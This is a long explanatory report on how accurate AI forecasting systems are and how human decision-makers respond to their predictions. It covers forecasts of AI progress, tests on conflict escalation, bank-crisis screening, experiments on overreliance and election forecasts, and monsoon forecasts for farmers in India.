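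Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts years ahead, although competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check. An ideal test would ask a model with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that Americans' colds will be halved by 2040. For now, that forecast can be judged only by its reasoning and sources, because there is no track record of similar forecasts.

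### A 5% forecast that came true

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Millennium Problems are seven famous maths problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI solved one in September, as Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reported. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. Computer checks confirmed the proof a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

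If forecasters are well calibrated, one in twenty of the events they give a 5% chance will still happen, and people will remember that one and forget the other nineteen. The miss does worsen their Brier score, which is 0.95², or about 0.90, instead of the 0.0025 they would have scored if no problem had been solved.

One miss can still change how much somebody should trust the forecasters, but the size of the change depends on what else that person knows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that forecasters are biased about AI, so that what they call 5% really happens 30% of the time. A Millennium Problem is six times as likely to be solved if they are biased as if they are not, so a solution raises the odds of bias from 1:4 to 6:4, or from 20% to 60%. An observer who began with only a 2% suspicion would end at about 11%.

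The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

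Forecasters have done better at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

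The misses are also correlated, because AI's abilities tend to rise together and faster progress than expected can make many forecasts wrong at once. A sceptic could count the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large error. Likewise, the Riemann proof adds little to the case against the 5% forecast, because it and the September result came from the same surge in AI's mathematical ability.

Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little. This works badly when the underlying conditions change fast, as they have in AI and sometimes do at the start of a crisis. The institute's researchers told Scott Alexander that instructing a system to assume rapid AI progress does not help, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what that progress would lead to.

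### Tests on armed conflict

Researchers' most recent tests of language models on crises have involved conflict, and in one the models did poorly. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on whether fighting would escalate in 660 cases from 22 countries. English-language media covered the most reported of these conflicts 224 times as heavily as the least reported. Llama predicted escalation in every case from the little-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the heavily covered countries and missed all five that occurred. A simple statistical model beat both using eleven measurements of recent events and no information about which country they came from.

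The language models' forecasts seem to have been based on countries' reputations and not on what had changed in recent weeks. Current systems, which search the news and combine several models, may not have this fault. But a ministry should check before relying on one, particularly for wars that few journalists cover, about which officials have the least other information.

Even a good score on such tests would not show whether AI can forecast the hardest case, the outbreak of war in a peaceful country. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) counts a conflict as escalating if deaths over the next 14 days exceed 130% of the recent two-week level. Its main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, which all had armed conflicts already, and 21% of the cases escalated. Wars break out in peaceful countries far less often than such escalations occur, so a test would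 need thousands of cases to include more than a handful of outbreaks.

Comparable public tests on famines, epidemics and bank panics are hard to find. A general tournament may have one question about an outbreak, which is far too few to measure skill. Good Judgment gives a banking example. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung sharply towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market prices would have swung with the market. That is plausible, but nobody ran such an AI at the time.

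### Ten crises in a thousand cases

AI forecasts are cheap enough to screen for crises on a large scale. Hindustan Times reported that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A bank supervisor could therefore check 1,000 banks for the price of one human forecast, but most of the alarms would be false, even if the system were very good.

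Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 banks are heading for a crisis. The system correctly flags 90% of them, which is 9. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

The system is no less skilful here than it would be with common events. The same two error rates give very different results as crises become rarer:

| Crises per 1,000 cases | Average number caught | Average number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
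| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210 (like the 21% of conflict cases that escalated) | 189 | 39.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The alarms are useful even though only 15% of them are correct. Before the screening, each bank had a 1% chance of a crisis. A bank with an alarm now has a 15% chance, and one without has about a 0.1% chance. The supervisor can find nine of the ten banks in trouble by checking only the 58 with alarms.

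Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of acting. Only nine of the 58 alarms are real, so responding to all of them is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a real one is at least about 6.5 times the cost of each response. If a discreet inspection costs $1 million and catching a crisis early saves $50 million, inspecting all the flagged banks costs about $58 million and saves $450 million. If the only possible response costs $20 million per bank, the total is about $1.2 billion, which exceeds the savings, so the supervisor should do nothing without better evidence.

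Such warnings are therefore most useful when they prompt a small first step, such as an inspection, a phone call or a second forecast by a different method. They are much less suitable as the sole basis for closing a bank or evacuating a city. Publishing them could also cause runs on 49 healthy banks.

A system that gives probabilities is more useful than one that only raises alarms. Some of the 58 flagged banks might have a 4% chance of a crisis and others a 60% chance. If the supervisor knew this, they could inspect the riskier banks first, and someone whose response is expensive could act only above a higher threshold.

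Overall accuracy scores barely reflect this kind of skill. A forecaster who assigns every bank a 1% chance of a crisis has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 (lower is better) but gives no warning. One who correctly assigns 15% to the flagged banks and 0.1% to the others scores 0.0086. The difference of 0.0013 is roughly a quarter of the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Even that larger gap is too small to show which of them is better. Two systems could therefore be tied on a leaderboard even though one is far better at spotting crises.

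Measuring directly how well a system predicts crises takes many crises. A system that has predicted nine out of ten has a hit rate of 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Developers can test predictions of bank failures on several decades of past cases, provided the model has no information about which banks failed. There have been too few pandemics or wars between major powers for a similar test.

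### How predictable world events are

AI forecasters may have caught up with the best people because both are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict, or because the systems are passing the human level as they continue to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that the limit is near. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box office takings. Most of the remaining error might be chance, which no forecaster could remove.

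Scott Alexander replies that these percentages make the markets look worse than they were. Adding teams' win-loss records to a simple sports model that used only home advantage improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved on that by another 0.4, half the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also try to keep matches unpredictable, by capping salaries and giving weaker teams first choice of new players, whereas nobody does this for geopolitics.

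The Brier scores support this. On sports, the markets scored about 0.21, which is about 0.04 better than always answering 50%. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters scored about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always answering 50%. A calibrated forecaster would score 0.21 if every question were a 70–30 bet, and 0.12 if every question were about 86–14.

A score of 0.12 does not show how much forecasts could still improve. World events might be that uncertain, in which case the professionals already know the odds and nobody can do better. Or many of the outcomes might have been nearly certain to anyone with enough information and understanding. The only way to find out is for somebody to score better on the same kind of question.

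Alexander puts the chance that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people at about 70%. On a rough scale where GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, professional superforecasters score about 35 and the best human team scores 40 to 50. Alexander assumes that AI will improve on people by as much as earlier advances in forecasting improved on what came before, which gives possible ceilings of 56 and 65 for AI. Some of the figures used to calculate these ceilings are guesses, so the ceilings show only that moderate further gains would not be surprising.

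Market prices are probably not the limit of forecasting accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, the day before the US elections of November 2026, superforecasters' predictions for 16 Senate races had a better Brier score (0.086) than the prediction market Polymarket (0.101). Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters would have scored better either way. Much of the difference came from their greater confidence in Democrats who went on to win. A single national swing can decide many races at once, so 16 races on one night are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated events.

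Metaculus's contests between professionals and bots may help to settle the dispute. The bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. Wilson found that last gain too small to distinguish from chance. It could be the start of a plateau or chance variation in one season. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next year or two, the limit on AI accuracy is not at the human level.

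The limit also depends on how far ahead the question looks. Weather forecasts lose their value about 15 days out. Politics and finance may also have horizons, but nobody knows how long they are. If AI systems keep getting better at forecasting a month ahead but stop improving at forecasting a year ahead, that would provide a first measurement of those horizons.

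## Experiments on people given predictions or analysis

An accurate forecast is useful only if it helps the people who read it make better decisions. They might ignore it or follow it even when it is wrong, and researchers call the second problem overreliance. Supporters of analysis-only systems can argue that people who receive only evidence have to reason for themselves, so they learn more and catch more of the AI's mistakes. Several researchers have tested this idea by giving some people an AI's answer and others only its evidence.

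Most of these experiments used questions about the present whose answers the researchers already knew, such as whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion. These experiments therefore compare analysis with recommendations or estimates about the present, and are evidence about forecasting only by analogy.

### Evidence with and without an answer

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a real emergency. Thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. In each case, a recorded voice described the patient for about a minute and a half. They had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed neurosurgery. In three cases they had no AI. In three others, a display collected the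 key facts as the voice gave them and highlighted abnormal readings. In the other six, the same display ended with an estimate of the patient's risk and a recommendation.

Without AI, the clinicians made the correct decision about 56% of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the information may not have helped.

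These results do not show that recommendations are better than information alone. The direct comparison gave an odds ratio of 1.44 in favour of recommendations, with an interval of 0.96 to 2.14, so the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 decisions in each group, but the clinicians made 204 with information alone and 408 with recommendations.

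Some of the advantage appeared before the recommendations. Clinicians who settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking had seen the same kind of display in both conditions, yet they were right 64% of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in the others. Part of this gap arises because a few clinicians later corrected wrong early answers, which removed those answers from the early group and raised its accuracy. But only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, and chance may explain the rest of the gap.

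Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were deliberately wrong, but they did little damage. In 71 decisions, the clinician was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared. Two of those answers then changed from right to wrong, and in six others the clinician's first answer was wrong. In about a third of decisions, though, the recommendation came too late to matter because the clinician had already moved on to the next case.

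Clinicians also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before their experiment, and 17 wanted the system to recommend treatments, while 15 wanted it to give a probability. One physician asked about a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In the experiment, 12 of the 35 clinicians ignored the recommendations. One participant, a surgeon, objected that many such decisions rest on "values and not data".

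### Lower standards of evidence

A recommendation can change how people judge evidence even if it does not change how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set had a particular theme. Some sets contained misleading words. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had only the tools.

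The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Benk and Miller therefore looked at how much evidence people required before they said yes, using a measure from signal detection theory:

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person finds, and F is the share of false themes the person accepts. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0. A person with a higher c demands more evidence before accepting a theme.

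A bank inspector who flags 50% of troubled banks and 1% of sound ones has a c of about 1.16, the same as the baseline in the experiment. Recommendations with explanations lowered c by 0.34. The same drop, with no change in skill, would lead the inspector to flag about 63% of troubled banks and 2.4% of sound ones. Among 1,000 banks, 10 of them in trouble, the inspector would catch about six troubled banks instead of five and raise about 23 false alarms instead of 10.

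Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It is not necessarily harmful, because people stayed well on the cautious side of neutral, which is a c of zero. Whether the inspector should accept 13 more false alarms to catch one more troubled bank depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed bank. But the system's designer has influenced that choice, perhaps without the inspector noticing.

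Recommendations without explanations lowered c by only 0.19, so adding an explanation did not make people more demanding. The tools alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from no AI. Each figure has a standard error of 0.06, so the gap between them is small. The evidence that recommendations lower people's standards more than analysis does is therefore strongest for recommendations with explanations.

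People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. People given only the tools took much longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. The extra 20 seconds is trivial for a bank inspector but may matter to a trauma team.

### When evidence doesn't help

Miller proposed that AI systems stop recommending answers and instead offer evidence for and against each possibility, an approach called "Evaluative AI". Kornowicz (2024) tested it on 375 people in Germany in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored these estimates with the Brier score, so the task resembled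 forecasting, although the incomes were already known.

| Help from the AI | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| A probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| A probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Each person made only four estimates, and the AI's score on such cases was 0.178, not much better than that of people without help, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. The groups with evidence were clearly slower.

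The evidence did not make people think harder either. Only 63% of those who could request the evidence looked at both sides for all four people. When participants explained their decisions, those without AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, while those with any kind of AI help mentioned two or fewer. People can apparently rely on a list of evidence instead of thinking for themselves, much as they can with an answer.

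Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues that had the opposite result. Their participants judged whether house prices were low, medium or high, and those who received evidence for several possibilities made better decisions without taking longer. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. Whether an analysis-only system helps may depend on such design details.

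### Learning from explanations

The best experimental result for the analysis-only position concerns learning. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, first without help, then with help, then without it again. The researchers measured improvement as a fraction of the maximum possible, so a rise from 50% to 75% correct counts as 0.5.

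| Help from the simulated AI | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| The same, but only after the person had chosen | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Explanation alone | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The three rows come from separate experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people. In each experiment, participants also answered questions about other nutrition facts without AI, and learned only whether they were right. On those facts, they improved by 0.14 to 0.19 on the later question. All three kinds of AI help improved decisions at the time, but only an explanation on its own produced significantly more learning than answering without AI. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants confirmed the result.

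Even people who chose before seeing the recommendation did not learn. This result is a warning for designers who hope to prevent overreliance by asking users to answer first. Gajos and Mamykina cite earlier work in which this step made people follow AI advice less blindly, but it does not seem to have made them study the explanation.

However, the explanations were unusually easy to use. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" practically gives the answer if only one of the meals contains avocado, whereas a sentence about a bank's bond losses would not settle whether the bank will fail. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiments cannot show whether explanations help people catch its mistakes. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking learned more from the explanations than others (0.39 compared with 0.26).

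How much learning matters depends on what the user will do next. A trainee bank supervisor who will later work without the system may benefit more from an explanation, while a minister who must decide tonight whether to rescue a bank mostly needs the best available answer.

### People who forecast with an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

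The first assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately biased one reduced it by 28%. The difference between the two was not significant. This is surprising because the biased assistant, by itself, overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the first assistant.

One confusing question about the Bitcoin network's computing power had a large effect on these results. Without it, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. That ranking makes more sense, but Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question only after seeing the data.

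The experiment does not show that forecasts helped people more than analysis would have. The control group's chatbot gave no forecasts, but it was also a weaker model, and either difference could explain the result. Perhaps people improved because they discussed the question with a more capable model, whatever forecasts it gave. That would explain why even the biased assistant helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the improvement. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment does not compare assisted people with unaided people either.

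Assistants may also affect a group's combined forecast differently from its members' individual forecasts. Organisations often combine forecasts by taking the median, which works best when people make different mistakes. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant reduced the average person's error but made the group's median forecast less accurate, with an error of 0.28 compared with 0.15 in the control group. With that question included, it improved the median. These results are therefore inconclusive, but a ministry whose advisers all consult the same system should not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

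### A later test on prediction-market questions

A more recent pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), used stronger models and came closer to a direct test. Participants forecast live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, some without AI and others with access to one of four language models. Ming then sorted the participants with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

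| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Market price | 0.035 |
| 9 people who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | 0.055 |
| 24 people who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 0.104 |
| 35 people without AI | 0.147 |
| 9 people who used the AI to check their own guess | 0.317 |

The 42 people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest they used the model to reinforce what they already believed.

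When an AI forecasts better than its users, most of them would improve by copying its number, so warning them against overreliance could make their forecasts worse. The nine best users are the exception, but Ming identified them from how they worked, so the study cannot show that other people would do as well by imitating them. The nine also scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's points of view.

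In a side experiment, another 30 people used a small "Socratic" model that Ming had adjusted to withhold answers and prompt them to reason. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Thirty percent reasoned closely with the model, up from 21% in the main study, and they scored 0.042. In groups of this size, the difference between 30% and 21% could easily be chance.

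This study comes closest to directly comparing prediction with analysis in forecasting, and it gives the analysis-only position little support. Withholding answers seems to have made the copiers less accurate, without clearly turning more people into good forecasters. Users also hated it, rating their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10, and outside a laboratory they could ask a different chatbot. But the Socratic model was a version of the weakest model, its users formed a separate pool, and Ming describes the study as preliminary.

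### When an AI predicts what you will do

Predictions can also influence the people whose behaviour they describe. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The player does not know the prediction, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. No AI actually made any predictions, but the players did not know this.

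In the first study, 41% of players gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled Box B. In the second, with 601 players, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% with a random device. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the AI made the odds of giving up the dollar 3.4 times as high.

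Giving up the dollar can make sense to a player who treats the choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, such a player expects 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) from both, so Box B alone is better if p is above two-thirds. But players in the second study guessed on average that the AI would be right 62% to 63% of the time, which is below that threshold. Those who gave up the dollar did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than the others did. Some said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected. That cannot make them money, because Box B is empty whenever the AI expects a player to take both. Confusion may therefore explain part of the effect.

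The third study used written scenarios. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire a candidate, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will seek interviews elsewhere, so the candidate gains nothing by turning down another interview. Across three such scenarios, people made the pointless sacrifice in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, and forbidding AI systems to predict would still leave people exposed to human predictions, which influenced them at least as much.

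In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted that half the players would take only Box B and that the other half would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for the second group, and the share of those players who took it alone fell to 31% by the last round. The share hardly changed in the first group. The AI's overall accuracy therefore rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed.

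Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could have happened even if the players did not believe in the AI, because they could see that Box B was always empty and that taking both boxes at least paid a dollar. The prediction came true more often because it determined what they could earn. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would have thought the AI was getting better at understanding people.

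The players never saw the prediction before they chose, so hiding a forecast from the people it describes does not prevent this effect. An employer or lender that acts on secret predictions could change how applicants behave if the applicants know the predictions exist. The finding is less relevant to a forecast that a bank will fail, because no depositor's payoff depends on what an AI predicted that depositor would do.

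### Election forecasts and the decision to vote

Election forecasters can describe the same lead as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. If polls give a candidate 52% of the vote with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate's chance of winning is 84%, because a tie is one standard error away. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020).

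Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people read the two kinds of figure. They told 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race and gave them the leading or trailing candidate's expected vote share, the chance of winning, or both. These were the average answers when the candidate was well ahead:

| What people read | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
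| --- | --- | --- |
| The candidate will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| The candidate has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read a candidate's probability of winning expected a landslide. Almost 9% of those who saw only the probability gave roughly the same figure for the vote share, as if they had confused the two. But people who read the probability also estimated the candidate's chance of winning more accurately than those who read the vote share. Each format corrected one mistake and encouraged another, which is a reason to publish both. Both figures are forecasts, so the experiment does not compare prediction with analysis.

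A second experiment tested behaviour. In each of five rounds, 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it did not. Beforehand they saw a chance of winning and a vote share, both chosen at random by the researchers. When the chance of winning was 30% or 70%, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower than at even odds. At 10% or 90%, it was 6.9 points lower. Changes in the vote share, which ranged only from 40% to 60%, had no detectable effect.

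Effects of this size could matter in a close election, but only if they were larger for one side than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that being ahead discouraged people more than being behind. Their argument that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 relies on other evidence, mainly that the websites and television channels that featured forecasts had more liberal audiences.

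The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that the first experiment showed that people were underconfident. Gelman found no evidence for this, but people in the table who read 87% put the candidate's chance at only about 70%, which supports Silver on one point. Two other researchers, Urminsky and Shen, found no significant effect on people's intention to vote in studies with 854 participants (p = 0.13). One of the *Projecting Confidence* team replied that intentions are a poor test, because 93% of people in their survey said they would vote, and saying so takes no effort.

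Urminsky also pointed out that a probability changes people's beliefs least when a race is close, which is when a few missing voters matter most. After reading both papers, Gelman did not know whether forecasts could swing a real election. The voting game shows that a probability can discourage people from making a small effort, but it doesn't show how many would stay at home after months of campaigning and pressure from friends and family.

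### From the laboratory to a crisis

In most of these experiments, participants could not change what they were judging, such as how much fat avocados contain. In a bank run, each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do, so a small change in each person's behaviour can greatly change the outcome. An experiment on individuals can show how one person reacts to a forecast of 12%, but not how much the forecast changes the outcome when a million people read it at once.

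Cases that call for action are also much more common in the laboratory than in real life. Half of the borderline decisions in the trauma experiment called for treatment, but real crises are so rare that most alarms about them are false. Some bank supervisors might start to ignore the alarms, and others might keep acting on every one. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which would happen. Kornowicz's participants made four estimates, and Naito and Shirado's played at most five rounds.

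The experiments also involved only small rewards and penalties. A good income estimate earned a bonus of a few pounds, and nobody risked losing a job over a bad one. Real officials may follow a forecast because they fear blame for ignoring it, or ignore it because they would have to defend the decision themselves. Clinicians told Mastrianni and colleagues that they worried about legal trouble if they rejected a system's recommendation, but anonymous volunteers judging simulated patients did not face that risk.

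Several of the AI systems were deliberately designed to give right answers only 70% or 75% of the time, and the main forecasting experiment used a model from 2023. As systems improve, overreliance does less harm on ordinary questions, because the advice is usually better than the user's own judgment. Overreliance could remain dangerous in an unfamiliar crisis, where the system may fail and users who have learned to trust it may be slow to notice.

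A better experiment would give two groups of officials the same facts and analysis from the same model, but give only one group the model's forecasts. The officials could work through past bank failures and near-failures with the names and dates removed, and researchers could score each decision by the money it would have saved or lost. This would separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of a stronger model, which Schoenegger and colleagues could not do. It would still not show what depositors would have done if a forecast had leaked.

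## What happened where predictions were put to use

Whether a prediction did any good depends on whether it was accurate, whether anyone acted on it, whether the action helped, and whether analysing the past and present alone would have worked as well. These are easiest to establish for weather forecasts, because they cannot change the weather. They are harder to establish for predictions about schoolchildren, patients and crime, because a prediction about people can change the outcome that would show whether it was right.

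### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

Small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide what to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate from Indian records that a three-week delay reduces rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. A forecast doesn't change when the rain comes, so anyone with a rain gauge can check it fairly. But the harvest also depends on what farmers do. A farmer who expects a long season can plant more land and grow cotton, while one who expects a short season can save the money or find other work.

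Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 250 villages, with about five households in each. They offered a forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and neither in the other 100, which served as a control group. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which uses a statistical method, not a language model, to predict the start of the rains about 40 days ahead. The researchers told farmers that it had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years. That year it predicted rain between 11 and 19 June, then a dry spell, then continuous rain after 29 June, and the weather followed this pattern closely.

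Farmers in the forecast villages ended up with beliefs about the start date that were 26% closer to the truth than those of the control group. What they did next depended on what they had expected before. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives these changes compared with similar farmers in the control group:

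| What farmers had expected | What the forecast meant for them | Land planted | Overall farm investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An early monsoon | A worse season than expected | Down 22% | Down 0.08 standard deviations (may be chance) |
| An average monsoon | No news | No change | No change |
| A late monsoon | A better season than expected | Up 21% | Up 0.31 standard deviations |

A study that looked only at average planting could easily have missed these effects, because the increases and decreases largely cancel out.

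The forecast seems to have helped. Food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the control villages (p = 0.040), and a combined index of welfare was 0.06 standard deviations higher (p = 0.048). Both results are only just significant at the usual 5% level. The welfare gain is slightly more than half the gain other researchers found for a large irrigation scheme, which costs far more.

Profits are harder to interpret, because floods in early July hit many of the villages. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who learned the season would be better than they expected earned about $493 more from farming, and those who learned it would be worse earned about $341 less. Both estimates are imprecise, but the second doesn't fit well with the claim that everybody gained. The farmers who learned the season would be worse earned an estimated $80 more from other businesses, which doesn't make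 up the difference, though they had also put less land at risk.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that one season's profits cannot show whether a forecast was worth having. A farmer may sensibly buy lower-yielding, drought-tolerant seed as insurance, and then the drought may not come. They would instead measure whether farmers change their decisions. That is a reasonable test only if the forecast is calibrated and farmers understand it, since a confident but wrong forecast would change decisions too.

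The trial had no group that received only analysis, such as a leaflet listing the dates on which past monsoons had started. This matters because the forecast was for an average monsoon. The average farmer already expected roughly the right date, but individual farmers' expectations differed by up to four weeks. A leaflet with the average date might have corrected many of those errors that year, but it would have misled farmers in a year with a late monsoon, when a forecast is most valuable.

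The trial also covered only one season, in which the forecast was right. The forecast's past record suggests it would be off by more than a week in about one year out of four. The trial can't show how much farmers would lose in such a year, or whether they would believe the next forecast.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon by weekly text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts covered up to four weeks ahead and relied on two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes the tests on six models that guided the choice.

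Aitken and colleagues, who designed the forecasts, held them to a stricter standard than the average date on which the rains have started in the past, which forecasters often use for comparison. A farmer still waiting for the rains on 26 June can revise that date without a forecast. In one region, past records alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the following week, but the chance rises to 42% if the years in which they had already started by 26 June are excluded. A forecast could beat the first figure and still add nothing to what the farmer knows.

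At longer lead times, the AI models on their own failed this stricter test, so the researchers combined them with the updated historical odds. For forecasts one week ahead over the 2000–2024 seasons, the combination had a Brier score about 15% better than the updated odds alone. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but remained at four weeks.

These figures are unusually direct evidence on whether prediction adds anything to analysis. An analysis-only system could report how often the rains began within a week in years when they were already late, and a farmer could treat that frequency as a forecast. The AI models improved modestly on that forecast, mostly in the last week or two before the rains.

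The 2025 season was a good test because the monsoon was unusual, arriving early and then stopping its northward movement for about 20 days. According to Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*, the ministry said its forecasts had correctly identified the pause. Aitken and colleagues report that the forecasts' Brier score that year was about 20% better than the score from using average past dates, which is the easier of the two comparisons.

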